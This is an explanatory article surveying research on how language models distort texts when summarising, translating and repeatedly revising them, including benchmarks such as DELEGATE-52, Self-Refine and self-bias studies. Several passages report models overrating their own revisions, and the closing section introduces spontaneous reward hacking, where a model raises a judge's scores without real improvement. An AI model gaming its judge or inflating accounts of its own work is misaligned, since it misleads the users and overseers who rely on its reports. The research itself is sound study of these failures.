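| GPT-4 Turbo | 50% | 56% |
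| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 80% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89% | 93% |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 87% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 24% |

Asking for accuracy made every model in this study worse except Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Belem and colleagues had more success with paraphrases when they told models to keep the original level of certainty. Perhaps an instruction has to name what should be preserved, which "no inaccuracies" does not do. Removing randomness cut the odds of a generalised conclusion by 76% in one of the two studies but increased distortion in the other, so it is not a dependable remedy.

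These percentages include mild cases. Changing a report that coffee "did not result in" more premature heartbeats to a statement that it "does not significantly increase" them counts as a generalisation, though many readers would accept it. A general conclusion can also be warranted, but Peters and Chin-Yee measured only fidelity to the text, not whether the evidence could support the wider claim.

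Experts can shorten a paper without broadening its claims. Peters and Chin-Yee also compared 100 medical articles with summaries that experts had written for *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors. The experts' summaries were not significantly more general than the articles, while the odds of a generalised conclusion were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in the experts'. But the experts were writing for other specialists, and a university press office might do no better than the models.

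One possible cause, suggested in *Generics in science communication* (2026), is that models overestimate the credibility of broad claims. But Belem and colleagues found that models were no more likely to strengthen claims they already treated as true, which fits poorly with this explanation.

### Faithfulness scores for later models

Peters and Chin-Yee tested their newest models in March 2025. Later that year, Vectara, a company that sells hallucination detectors, relaunched its public leaderboard with more than 7,700 articles from fields such as law, medicine and sport. Each model must summarise an article using only the information in it, and the summary can be at most a fifth as long as the article. Vectara's detector then scores the summary from 0 to 1, and anything below 0.5 counts as a hallucination.

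Gemini 3 Pro, then just released, had a hallucination rate of 13.6%. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok-4 were all above 10%, while the much smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had the lowest rate, 3.3%. Rates were higher for long or complex articles.

The ranking depends on a single automatic detector, with the usual weaknesses of such detectors. Tamber, Bao and colleagues (2025), some of them at Vectara, built a judge that is first given errors people have marked in other models' summaries of the same article. It agreed with human labels much better than ordinary detectors, but people must first annotate summaries of each article.

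FACTS Grounding, a benchmark from Google DeepMind (2024), scores answers to requests about a document. Model judges first reject answers that do not properly address the request, then decide whether the document supports the rest. This stops a model from scoring well by copying one safe sentence. *The FACTS Leaderboard* reports that Gemini 3 Pro came first overall but scored 69.0% on grounding, below the 74.2% of its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro. GPT-5 scored 69.6% and Claude 4.5 Opus 62.1%. A failed answer may be unhelpful rather than unfaithful, so these figures do not mean that about a third of answers contained hallucinations.

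The scores are for models from late 2025 and may not hold for later ones. But on both benchmarks, Gemini 3 Pro was less faithful to its source than an older Google model, so its greater general ability had not made it more faithful.

### Packing more facts into the same summary

All of these studies scored a summary written once. Adams, Fabbri and colleagues (2023), in *From Sparse to Dense*, had GPT-4 rewrite its own summaries. With their prompt, Chain of Density, the model first writes a deliberately vague summary of about 80 words. It then finds one to three missing names or other specific details, and rewrites the summary at the same length to include them without losing anything already there. It repeats this step until it has five versions, with the article in its prompt throughout.

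In summaries of 100 news articles, the average number of named entities per summary rose from 6.4 in the first version to 12.1 in the fifth, with no increase in length. Four of the researchers then read each article with its five summaries in random order and chose the best summary.

| Version | Entities per word or word piece | First-place votes | GPT-4's rating for coherence | GPT-4's rating for support by the article |
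|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.089 | 8.3% | 4.96 | 4.96 |
| 2 | 0.129 | 30.8% | 4.92 | 5.00 |
| 3 | 0.148 | 23.0% | 4.84 | 5.00 |
| 4 | 0.158 | 22.5% | 4.75 | 5.00 |
| 5 | 0.167 | 15.5% | 4.61 | 4.97 |

The second version got the most votes, but 61% went to later versions, so the raters liked some added detail. The last rewrite was less popular than the three before it. The four raters, who had all helped write the paper, agreed only slightly more than chance would predict (Fleiss' kappa of 0.11).

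They did not rate faithfulness separately. Only GPT-4 did, on a scale from 1 to 5, and it gave every version almost full marks for being supported by the article. With scores this close to the maximum, there is no way to tell whether the rewrites were faithful or GPT-4 was a lenient judge of its own summaries.

An example in the paper suggests that details were lost. In the second summary of a report on a Grand Prix, Fernando Alonso "managed to avoid the collision" between two other cars. In the third, he only "witnessed the incident". The fourth describes damage to one car's front wing and the other's rear end, and the fifth mentions only "damage". The prompt required the model to keep all of these details, although a short summary can do without them.

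Readers can also prefer a less precise text. In *A Human-in-the-Loop Corpus for LLM-Based Simplification of Scientific Summaries* (2026), readers from other scientific fields found a model's simplified summary easier to understand than the original in 73 of 92 judgments. Some simplifications replaced technical terms such as "NP-hard", which has an exact mathematical meaning, with vaguer paraphrases. Experts then edited the simplified versions to preserve the scientific meaning.

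### Summaries of summaries

GPT-4 could look back at the article each time it rewrote a summary. Many systems cannot. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes AI agents that save memory by keeping a running summary. If *S*ₜ is the summary after step *t* and *e*ₜ is the new information, the next summary is

*S*ₜ₊₁ = Summarise(*S*ₜ + *e*ₜ).

This formula does not include the original record, so a detail dropped from one summary cannot return unless it appears again in new information. Any invented detail becomes part of the input to the next step. *MaxIM* (2026) adds a theoretical argument about training. A model rewarded only for summaries that help predict a later answer can earn that reward by inventing plausible text that points to the answer. The paper therefore adds a training term that ties the summary to the actual history.

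Scientific abstracts raise a similar problem. An abstract is already a summary, and if it overstates the study's findings, a faithful summary of it will too. *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (2026) reports that articles state their main result more strongly in the conclusion than in the discussion, and warns that a model with access only to the abstract may sound too certain. Abstracts may also be getting less cautious. *SciZoom* (2026) found that hedging words such as "may" and "suggest" became 22.8% less frequent in machine-learning abstracts after language models came into use, though the timing doesn't prove that the models caused the drop.

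Repeated summarising does not always do noticeable harm. *DTCRS* (2026), a method that builds a tree of summaries to help a model answer questions, accepts slight hallucinations on the grounds that earlier work found that they have little effect on the answers. That is reasonable for question answering, where an error matters only if it affects an answer, but someone who reads the summary itself encounters every error in it.

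The best evidence that a revision step can improve faithfulness comes from *Context-Aware Hierarchical Merging for Long Document Summarization* (Ou and Lapata, 2025), which used books and court cases of more than 100,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). The usual method splits such a text into chunks, summarises each one, then repeatedly merges and re-summarises the summaries until one remains. Each merge can amplify earlier hallucinations. Ou and Lapata included source passages in every merge, either alongside the summaries or in place of them.

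With two Llama 3.1 models, merging with source passages beat ordinary merging on nearly every measure. Replacing the summaries with passages gave the largest gains in agreement with the source. For the smaller model, two versions of this method raised AlignScore on books by about 10 points. Across all the measures, keeping both the summaries and the passages gave the best results most often when a separate model picked out the key sentences.

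Part of the 10-point gain in AlignScore may come from copying, because wording can affect the score and a summary written from source passages is likely to reuse their words. But copied wording alone would not explain why the versions with source passages also did better on a different measure, which breaks summaries into single facts and compares them with those in an expert's summary.

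## How changes accumulate over repeated edits

An editing loop permanently loses details if each round starts from the latest version and never goes back to the source, as with an agent's running summary. The total loss depends on how the losses from separate rounds combine.

### A constant rate of loss

The simplest assumption is that each round of editing keeps the same share *r* of the remaining content, so the share left after *n* rounds is *r*ⁿ. Small losses then add up quickly. A model that keeps 99% of the content in each round leaves about 90% after ten rounds, and one that keeps 95% leaves about 60%.

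The assumption could fail in several ways. Some documents may be harder to damage than others, a later round may happen to repair an earlier error, and a model may do most of its damage in a few bad rounds. Testing the assumption takes long chains of edits and a way to measure what survived. Normally, someone would have to write the correct version of the document for every step.

### Edits that a second edit reverses

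*LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) uses a benchmark called DELEGATE-52, which pairs each editing instruction with another that reverses it. One of its documents is the accounting ledger of Hack Club, a non-profit organisation. The model first splits the ledger into a separate file for each expense category. Then, in a new session with no memory of the first, it merges the files back into one ledger in date order. A perfect model would return the original ledger, so the researchers only have to compare the two to find errors.

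If *s* is the original document and *M* is the model, one round trip produces

*ŝ* = *M*(*M*(*s*, forward instruction), reverse instruction),

and its score is the similarity between *s* and *ŝ*, from 0 to 100%. Each run chains ten round trips, or 20 edits, and each trip starts from the result of the one before. The benchmark has 310 sets of real documents from 52 fields, including accounting, crystallography, music notation and fiction. Most sets have fewer than ten pairs of instructions, so some edits recur later in a run. The model also receives several related files that it does not need, because people at work rarely hand over exactly the right documents.

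Some edits can't be reversed from the edited text alone. For example, reordering a report's sections erases their original order, so the instruction requires the model to save that order in a separate file.

The similarity score has to be unaffected by harmless changes but drop after small, serious ones. The researchers wrote a program for each field that breaks a document into its parts and compares them. For recipes, the ingredients and the steps each make up 40% of the score and the tips 20%. Changing 200 g of butter to 0.2 kg doesn't affect the score, but changing it to 800 g lowers it a lot. General-purpose measures did much worse. GPT-5.4's ratings of how well documents were preserved had a rank correlation of 0.63 with the specialised scores, and only 0.47 when the damaged document was about as long as the original. Models used as judges tended to overrate damaged documents that still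 looked like the original.

A model could get a perfect score by returning every document unchanged. To check for this, the researchers had GPT-5.4 classify 12,409 sampled edits, and it labeled 94% of them as at least partial attempts to follow the instruction. About 17% were only partial attempts, which are probably easier to reverse, so the scores may slightly overstate how well the models did.

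DELEGATE-52 uses only edits that have a unique reverse, so it cannot include "improve the writing style", the kind of editing this subject is mostly about. Its edits split, merge, sort, convert and reorganise documents, and nobody reviews the result between rounds. It therefore provides good evidence about how errors accumulate when a model repeatedly reworks a document, but only indirect evidence about polishing.

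### Nineteen models after ten round trips

Laban and colleagues tested 19 models. On average, documents lost half their score by the end of a run. Those edited by the three best models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, lost about a quarter. The table gives the results for ten of the models, along with the final score predicted by *r*ⁿ, where *r* is the score after the first round trip. Treating the score as the share of content that survives is a workable simplification.

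| Model | After 1 round trip | After 10, measured | After 10, predicted by *r*ⁿ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8% | 80.9% | 72% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2% | 73.1% | 55% |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3% | 71.5% | 56% |
| GPT-5.2 | 92.7% | 66.1% | 47% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92.2% | 66.0% | 44% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1% | 64.1% | 39% |
| Grok 4 | 91.7% | 59.3% | 42% |
| GPT-5 | 91.5% | 48.3% | 41% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 82.4% | 35.5% | 14% |
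| GPT-4o | 45.6% | 14.7% | under 1% |

The formula predicts worse results than all 19 models achieved, and it ranks some of them in the wrong order. GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 were almost level after one round trip but 16 points apart after ten, so a test of one or two edits is a poor guide to how a model will do over twenty.

### Why the loss slows down

GPT-5.4 lost 5.7% of the score in its first round trip. In the tenth, it lost less than 1% of what remained.

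Part of the reason is that the average covers very different documents. Suppose that half of them lose nothing in any round trip and the other half keep 88.6% each time. The average after one round trip is 94.3%, the same as GPT-5.4's. After ten, the second half is down to about 30%, so the overall average is 65%, compared with 56% if every document had kept 94.3% each time. The second half loses the most in the early round trips, and after that the average changes slowly.

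The losses also depend on whether the edits repeat. In a separate test on 50 of the fields, Laban and colleagues compared the usual mix of edits with runs that repeated a single edit and its reverse ten times. GPT-5.4 finished at 66.9% with the mix and 87.1% with the repeated edit, and the gaps were similar for the other three models tested. A model that repeats the same task seems to settle into a stable cycle, while each new kind of task brings new kinds of error. The main runs also repeat some edits in their later rounds, so the slowdown in losses is partly due to the test's design. The researchers suspect that ten different edits per document would have done more damage. Someone who asks for a different change in every round probably shouldn't count on the losses tapering off.

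Losses were still adding up after 100 edits. In these longer runs, which recycled the same instructions, GPT-5.4's score fell to 72.9% after 20 edits and 58.7% after 100. A constant rate of loss per edit would have left about 5% after 100. So *r*ⁿ overestimates the loss over long runs, though it correctly predicts that small losses keep accumulating.

### A few bad rounds do most of the damage

Few documents get a little worse in every round, even though the average score declines gradually. Critical failures, which Laban and colleagues define as round trips that lower the score by at least 10 points, account for 81% of GPT-5.4's losses, 86% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's and up to 97% of the weakest model's. In many other rounds, the document comes back almost perfect.

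For GPT-5.4, 13.9% of runs had a critical failure in the first round trip, and 55.2% had at least one by the tenth. Critical failures lowered the score by an average of 26.4 points across all runs, or roughly 48 points for each run that had any. The final average of 71.5% therefore combines many documents in fairly good condition with many that are badly damaged, and a user with only one document cannot know in advance which kind it will be.

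Among runs still free of critical failures, the risk of failure also fell over time, reaching about 4% by the tenth round trip. At a constant 13.9% per round, about 78% of all runs would have failed by the end. Either sturdier documents or repeated edits would produce this pattern, and the published figures don't distinguish between the two explanations.

Better models do better mainly because their critical failures are rarer and come later. By the end, 38% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's runs had one, compared with 96% of GPT-4o's. Because these failures can come late, early spot checks can miss them. Checking only GPT-5.4's first round trip would reveal no critical failure in about six out of seven runs, but more than half of the runs would go on to have one.

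### Which documents suffer most

Python was the only field in which most models scored at least 98% after 20 edits, the level at which Laban and colleagues call a model ready for delegated work. Seventeen of the 19 models reached that level in Python, but Gemini 3.1 Pro reached it in only 11 of the 52 fields. Models may handle code so well because it has a strict structure and developers can train them on it with automatic tests.

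Prose seems harder to edit without loss. In single round trips with GPT-5.2, science and engineering documents kept an average of 97.3% and everyday documents 89.9%. Documents with more of the small connecting words common in prose lost more, and repetitive ones lost less. Both effects are modest, at about a quarter of a standard deviation. Documents kept an average of 94.0% in tasks with one kind of operation, such as sorting, and 82.6% in tasks that combined five.

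Scores fall further when documents are longer. In tests of GPT-5.4, Laban and colleagues cut the same documents to different sizes and applied the same edits. A document of about 1,000 tokens scored 97.3% after one round trip and 91.4% after ten. At about 10,000 tokens, the scores were 90.1% and 59.9%. Each extra 1,000 tokens lowered the score by about 0.7 points after one round trip and 3.6 points after ten. They describe this as a snowball effect, but that seems too strong, because the harm from length accumulates without accelerating. An extra loss of 0.7 points in each of ten round trips would come to 7 points, about twice what they measured.

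Unneeded files do more harm as edits accumulate. Removing them raised GPT-5.4's score by 0.4 points after one round trip, but by 6.3 points after ten. GPT-5.2 showed a similar pattern, while for GPT-5.1 the benefit about doubled, from 3.3 points to 6.5. A short test with clean inputs would miss most of this harm.

### Tools did not help

Four GPT models did worse when Laban and colleagues gave them simple tools for reading files, writing files and running code. Their scores fell by 6 points on average, with GPT-5.4 dropping from 71.5% to 68.3% and GPT-4.1 from 49.5% to 40.4%. The scores fell even though tools that search, replace and run code should let a model patch a document instead of regenerating it.

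This is weaker evidence against patching than it seems, because the models often used the tools to write out whole files, which is still regeneration. GPT-4.1 edited by running code only 10% of the time, and GPT-5.4 did so 45% of the time. When working with tools, the models also read two to five times as much input, including some of the unneeded files. The researchers wanted tasks that require understanding the text, so they chose ones that no short program could complete. A system that forced small, local edits might do considerably better, at least on tasks that allow them.

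### From missing content to wrong content

A damaged document can have parts missing or parts that are present but wrong. To separate the two, Laban and colleagues counted the elements of each document, such as the ingredients in a recipe, before and after a round trip. Let *c* be the share of the original number of elements that came back, with a maximum of 1, and let *s* be the similarity score. The total loss, 1 − *s*, then divides into

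deletion = 1 − *c*, and corruption = *c* − *s*.

If a recipe with ten ingredients has nine after editing and scores 0.7 out of 1, deletion accounts for 0.1 of the loss and corruption for 0.2.

For GPT-4o and GPT-5 Nano, two of the weakest models, deletion accounted for 70 to 73% of the loss. For Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, it accounted for only 22 to 27%, and the rest was corruption. These shares are based on counting, so if a model drops one ingredient and invents another, the total stays the same and the loss is classed as corruption. A second analysis, which labelled individual failures by type, found a much smaller difference between models, with deletion making up 28% of the failures for Claude Opus 4.6 and 43% for GPT-4o. Both analyses found that deletion made up a larger share for GPT-4o than for Claude Opus 4.6, but the size of the difference is uncertain.

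If the shift is real, the errors of better models are harder to notice. A reader can see that a ledger has lost a third of its entries because it is shorter, but finding several wrong amounts in a ledger that looks complete requires checking each line against the original.

### How far the results extend

After the paper drew attention, its authors' employer, Microsoft, published a clarification. *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* describes the benchmark, DELEGATE-52, as a stress test and diagnostic tool that does not measure whether users got what they wanted. Commercial systems can add verification steps, specialised tools and human oversight, which the benchmark leaves out. This is a fair point about the scope of the results, but the note gives no measurements of how much such checks help. Many people also edit documents by pasting them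 into a chat window, where the only checks are their own.

Models have also improved very quickly on this test. The November 2024 version of GPT-4o finished at 14.7%, and GPT-5.4, from March 2026, finished at 71.5%. The newest models tested date from early 2026, and later ones may well lose much less. Results for single edits suggest that the progress is uneven. In the code-repair tests by Zhu and colleagues, GPT-5.5 fixed 82% of the bugs at its high reasoning setting, but made over four times as much unnecessary change as Claude Opus 4.7. Each unnecessary change can introduce an error, but these tests did not chain edits together, so they do not show how either model would perform over twenty rounds.

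### A hundred rounds of translation

Changes also accumulate in ordinary prose when models translate it repeatedly. In *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025) had models translate 450 English passages into another language and back, up to 100 times. The passages were 100 to 200 words long and came from book summaries, film scripts and news articles. The main models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, were small by the standards of the time.

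In one news story, a lorry driver was fined after slabs fell off his lorry on a bend and wrote off a passing car worth £50,000. Llama repeatedly translated the story into Thai and back. After two rounds, the slabs had become a single slab and the car was only damaged. After ten, a bus had been fined $50,000 because of a large rock. After fifty, the bus was receiving $50,000 in compensation and there had been an explosion. After a hundred, the compensation was going to a small car. The number 50,000 stayed the same throughout, but its currency and what it referred to changed. Each version still reads like a sentence from a news report, though they become increasingly odd.

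The researchers measured the loss with FActScore, which breaks a text into single facts and has a judge, here Claude 3.5 Sonnet, check each one against the original. The score is the share of facts that the original supports, so it catches invented and altered facts but not omissions. Llama's score for the news articles fell slowly when they were translated through French, and on average about four and a half times as fast through Thai. Mistral lost facts faster than Llama through both languages. Mohamed and colleagues think the loss was greater through Thai because the models had seen less of it in training. In the hardest chain, each round passed through French, Thai, Chinese and German before returning to English, and the score fell to 0.054 after ten rounds. Ninety more rounds lowered it only to 0.04, because there were hardly any supported facts left to lose.

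Passing a text between different models did not reliably help or hurt. With French, a chain that mixed Llama and Mistral did worse than Llama alone. With Thai, the mixed chain did better than Mistral alone but worse than Llama alone. A stronger model can slow the damage a weaker one does but cannot undo it.

Mohamed and colleagues also tested rephrasing, which is closer to polishing. They had the models rephrase 30 of the news articles 100 times, with an instruction to preserve the full meaning. The wording quickly moved away from the original. Facts disappeared more gradually, but the losses continued through the hundredth round. Llama again lost the least, and a chain that combined three models lost the most. Repeating the instruction to preserve meaning in every round did not stop the drift, although nobody edits a text 100 times in this way and larger models would surely have done better.

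### Temperature and stricter instructions

Language models choose each word partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how much. At a temperature near zero, a model almost always picks the most probable word. Mohamed and colleagues varied the temperature as Llama translated 30 news articles into French and back. At a temperature of 1, facts disappeared fastest and the score kept falling. Near zero, the score dropped slightly in the first two rounds and then held steady.

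Without randomness, the same input always gives the same output, so once a round returns its text unchanged, every later round will too. With randomness, the same input can give a different output each time, so a text that stayed the same for 50 rounds may still change in the fifty-first.

The researchers conclude that distortion is unavoidable but that lower temperatures can reduce it. Their results are slightly more encouraging, since the accumulation nearly stopped at temperatures near zero. A low temperature seems to keep later rounds from adding errors, whatever errors the first round made. It doesn't necessarily make any single rewrite more faithful, and it did not do so for the one-off paraphrases of Belem and colleagues.

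Stricter prompts also preserved more of the facts and wording. The simplest prompt only asked for a translation. The standard one also asked the model to preserve all the original meaning, and the strictest listed rules, including not to add, omit or modify any details. This test again used only Llama and 30 articles, but its result agrees with the studies of single edits in which naming what to preserve reduced the changes without eliminating them.

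### Texts that settle into a stable form

Accumulated changes can follow a pattern in which many different versions of a text tend to approach a similar form. Biologists and anthropologists who study how stories change as people retell them call such a form an "attractor". In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) looked for attractors in chains of language models. They started with 20 texts written by people and used six models, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4o mini and Llama 3 70B. Each chain repeated one of three instructions for 50 steps: rephrase the text without changing its meaning, write something inspired by it, or continue it. The researchers automatically measured each text's toxicity, positivity, length and reading difficulty.

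To find an attractor, the researchers fitted a straight line that predicts a property at the end of the chain from its value at the start:

final value = *I* + *s* × initial value.

Running the chain again from its own endpoint applies the same line again. If *s* is between −1 and 1, the values approach *L* = *I*/(1 − *s*), and after *k* chains in a row the value is

*L* + *s*ᵏ × (initial value − *L*).

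Suppose that after one chain of edits, texts that needed 16 years of schooling need 12, and texts that needed 8 need 10. Then *s* is 0.25, *I* is 8, and both kinds of text approach a difficulty of about 10.7 years. Each further chain removes three quarters of the remaining distance.

The constant-loss formula is a special case in which *L* is zero, so everything is eventually lost. A positive *L* fits the first ten round trips of DELEGATE-52 much better. If GPT-5.4's scores were approaching a limit of 67%, they would reach about 80% after five round trips and 72% after ten, almost exactly as measured. But in longer runs the scores fell below 59%, so 67% was not the limit.

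In the chains of Perez and colleagues, toxicity fell quickly to almost nothing. Continuing a text produced the strongest attraction and rephrasing the weakest, and rephrasing left the mix of positive and negative texts mostly unchanged. GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 8B tended to shorten texts, while Mixtral and GPT-4o mini lengthened them. In one comparison, Mistral looked less toxic than Llama 3 8B after one step but considerably more toxic after nine. As with GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5, one could not tell from the first round which model would do better in the long run.

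These measures describe tone and form, not fidelity. In the experiment, a single round of AI revision moved most of the student essays on self-driving cars in the same direction. Repeated edits may move texts further that way, although the weak attraction found for rephrasing suggests that a tightly worded request limits how far they go.

A text that has reached an attractor can still contain errors, so a model returning it almost unchanged is not enough reason to stop editing. In the translation chains at a temperature near zero, the facts lost in the first two rounds were never recovered, even though the text then stayed stable for the rest of the hundred rounds.

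## Why a model's scores for its own revisions can rise without improvement

Many editing loops have a judge score each version and keep the higher-scoring one, rather than waiting for the text to stop changing. This works only if higher-scoring texts are better. When the same model writes and judges, its scores can rise for several rounds while human readers see no improvement.

### The Self-Refine loop

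Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Refine*, introduced the best-known loop of this kind. One model does everything, without extra training:

1. The model receives a task *x* and writes a first version, *y*₀.
2. It receives the task and the latest version, *y*ₜ, and writes feedback, *f*ₜ. The prompt contains examples of feedback that points to particular phrases and suggests a change.
3. The loop stops if it has reached a set number of rounds or if the feedback contains a signal to stop, such as a high enough score.
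4. Otherwise, the model receives the task with all the earlier versions and feedback, writes *y*ₜ₊₁, and returns to step 2.

The output is normally the last version, even if it is no better than the one before. For tasks where one quality can improve while another declines, such as inventing acronyms, the model also scores each version numerically, and these scores help select the output. The model can see the task throughout, but the same model writes the text and produces the feedback, the scores and the signal to stop.

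The researchers tried the loop on seven tasks with GPT-3.5, ChatGPT and GPT-4, for up to four rounds, and reported an average gain of about 20 percentage points. The table shows the results for GPT-4.

| Task | Basis of the score | GPT-4 alone | With Self-Refine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue replies | Preference | 25.4 | 74.6 |
| Reversing the sentiment of a review | Preference | 3.8 | 36.2 |
| Making code more readable | Preference, or GPT-4's view of the variable names | 27.4 | 56.2 |
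| Inventing acronyms | Preference | 30.4 | 56.0 |
| Writing text that includes up to 30 given concepts | Automatic check for the concepts | 15.0 | 45.0 |
| Speeding up code | Share of programs made faster | 27.3 | 36.0 |
| Maths problems | Share solved | 92.9 | 93.1 |

The preferences came from people who compared outputs without knowing which was which, and from GPT-4 as a substitute for human judges. On three of the tasks, GPT-4's preferences had a correlation of 68 to 82% with the human preferences.

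Across all three models, the gains average about 26 points on the four tasks scored by preference or by GPT-4, and 9 points on the three scored by an automatic check. Most of the 9-point average comes from the concept-writing task. The other two tasks, speeding up code and solving maths problems, gained an average of 3.5 points.

The largest gain in the table, 49 points for GPT-4's dialogue replies, is also less dramatic than it looks. For every model, the two dialogue scores add up to 100, so they seem to be the shares of head-to-head comparisons that each version won. If the loop had made no difference, each version would have won about 50%. GPT-4's refined replies won about 75%, which is 25 points above that level. The reported gain is larger because it is the difference between the refined replies' share and the original replies' share.

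Preference is a sensible way to score a dialogue reply or an acronym. People preferred the refined versions even to all four of ChatGPT's separate first attempts, so the loop did more than produce extra candidates. But none of the seven scores measures whether a revised text still agrees with a source, so the results can't show whether the loop is safe for editing a report.

No model gained more than 0.2 points on the maths problems, where the models struggled to find their own errors. In 94% of cases, ChatGPT's feedback was that everything looked good. The gains exceeded 5 points when an outside source told the model that its answer was wrong. Madaan and colleagues also examined 35 maths and code cases in which the loop of feedback and revision failed. In 61% of them the feedback proposed an unsuitable fix, and in 33% it misidentified where the error was. In the other 6%, the model failed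 to carry out good advice.

### How a scoring rule can select worse texts

A judge doesn't have to make any mistakes for its scores to mislead. Suppose that a judge measures fluency and fidelity perfectly, each out of 10, but gives fluency much more weight:

score = 0.8 × fluency + 0.2 × fidelity.

A revision that adds 1 point of fluency and costs 2 points of fidelity changes the score by 0.8 − 0.4 = +0.4, so the loop accepts it. Three such rounds have this effect:

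| Version | Fluency | Fidelity | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft | 5 | 9 | 5.8 |
| After round 1 | 6 | 7 | 6.2 |
| After round 2 | 7 | 5 | 6.6 |
| After round 3 | 8 | 3 | 7.0 |

The score has risen by 1.2 points, although the text has lost two thirds of its fidelity. This judge would accept any revision that loses less than four points of fidelity for each point of fluency it gains. Few people would choose that trade-off for a medical report, but a request to rate a text's "overall quality" leaves the weights to the judge. A blind judge gives fidelity a weight close to zero.

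Scores can also rise when the judge is unbiased. Suppose every version of a text is equally good, and the judge's mark is equally likely to be 1 point too high or 1 point too low. The average error for a single version is zero. With two versions, at least one gets a mark that is too high three times out of four, so if the loop keeps the higher-scoring version, the average error of its mark is +0.5. With four versions, it is +0.875. The winner's score is higher on average because the loop selects marks that are too high, even though the text has not improved.

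### Self-bias over ten rounds of translation

Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Pride and Prejudice*, measured how far a model's opinion of its own work departs from the work's quality. They call the difference self-bias. If *ŝ*ᵢ is the score a model is expected to give its output *i*, and *s*ᵢ is the output's true quality, then over *n* outputs

self-bias = (1/*n*) Σ (*ŝ*ᵢ − *s*ᵢ).

A positive self-bias means that the model overrates its own work. Whether its standards are high or low, a model can have a self-bias of zero as long as its scores are right on average.

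The main test was translation into English from Yoruba, Igbo, Javanese and Armenian, with 100 passages in each language. Six models, including GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Gemini, translated each passage, listed the translation's errors, and revised it for ten rounds. A perfect translation scores 0. Each minor error subtracts 1 point and each major error 5, down to a minimum of −25. Unlike Self-Refine, this loop kept a revision only if the model's own score for it was higher.

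Xu and colleagues mostly scored translations with BLEURT, an automatic measure of similarity to a human translation, because hiring people to mark them all would have cost too much. They rescaled its scores to match human ones. Over the ten rounds, GPT-4 and Gemini gave their own translations higher scores, but the translations did not improve as measured by BLEURT. One graduate student also marked 50 of the Yoruba translations by each of three models against human translations, before and after the ten rounds.

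| Model | Self-bias before revision | Self-bias after ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 8.06 | 14.6 |
| Gemini | 9.62 | 17.6 |
| GPT-3.5 | 19.6 | 21.9 |

The student found no measurable improvement in any of the three models' translations. If GPT-4's translations stayed equally good, its self-bias grew by 6.5 points because it stopped deducting for about one major error and one or two minor ones per translation. The exact figures deserve little trust because they come from only one person marking 50 examples, though BLEURT results across four languages are in the same direction.

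One of the Yoruba passages describes four-month-old mice that used to have diabetes but no longer do. GPT-4 first wrote, "we have four rats without diabetes that have developed diabetes", which turns the mice's age into a number of animals, changes mice to rats, and replaces the recovery with an illness. The human and GPT-4 both scored this −11. In the first revision, the rats were "healthy" and had developed diabetes. GPT-4 scored this −10 and the human scored it −12. In the second, they were "non-diabetic rats that have developed diabetes". GPT-4 gave this a perfect score of 0, while the human again gave −11.

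Between the first version and the third, "At this point" changed to "Presently", and "he added" changed to "he elaborated". Every serious error remained. GPT-4 was given the Yoruba original each time it judged, but it evidently could not process Yoruba well enough to benefit. Xu and colleagues deliberately chose languages that the models handled less well, because GPT-4 was already close to human level in languages such as Chinese. The effect is probably smaller when a model edits English using an English source.

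### What improved, and why the scores rose

During those ten rounds, the translations by GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Gemini became steadily more fluent and easier to understand by the UniEval metric, although their overall quality did not rise. We would expect this if the models gave fluency too much weight when judging their own translations.

Self-bias grew partly because the loop kept a revision only when the model's own score went up. The scores of the accepted versions could therefore never fall, so self-bias had to grow unless the translations improved just as fast. The effect of selection is clearer in another experiment, in which three smaller models each produced several translations of the same Yoruba passage and picked the one they scored highest. For Llama 2 7B, self-bias rose from 8.75 with a single translation to 14.1 for the best of four and 20.9 for the best of 32, because more candidates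 gave the model more chances to overrate one.

Self-bias also rose when there was nothing to select, so selection cannot be the whole explanation. Xu and colleagues took 100 English translations from an unrelated translation system and had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Gemini each paraphrase them in its own style. GPT-4 and Gemini had underrated the original translations. After the paraphrasing, all three models' scores were more generous relative to BLEURT, mainly because BLEURT scores fell without a matching fall in the models' scores. Since BLEURT compares a translation with one human version, some of that drop could come from harmless rewording. But some of the paraphrases surely lost meaning, so the models' scores should still have fallen.

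Self-bias can also grow alongside real progress. In a task like the concept-writing one, the share of GPT-3.5's texts that included every required concept rose from about 2% on the first attempt to about 20% by the fifth round. Its own estimate of that share rose much faster. After the fifth round it improved little, perhaps because a model that rates its text as complete is unlikely to check for missing concepts.

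More accurate feedback was enough to make GPT-4's revisions useful. When a separate tool with access to the human translation gave GPT-4 the location and severity of its errors, but not the corrections, the mice passage's score rose from −11 to −2 and then to −1. GPT-4 was already capable of translating the passage almost correctly.

### Essays scored inside and outside the loop

Reward hacking means raising a judge's score without raising the quality that the score stands for. The term comes from training, where a model's parameters change to earn more reward. *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024) showed that reward hacking can also happen within a single conversation, without any training.

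They started with 23 personal essays that people had written for college applications. One copy of a model acted as the judge, giving comments and scores from 1 to 10, and another acted as the author and rewrote the essay. After five rounds, each essay had six versions. The scoring guide covered grammar and punctuation, depth of ideas, vividness of detail, and style, along with an overall score. Everyone who scored an essay used this guide:

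- The judge inside the loop could see some of the earlier versions and comments, and its feedback shaped the next version.
- A judge outside the loop, running on the same model, saw one essay at a time and had no influence on the revisions.
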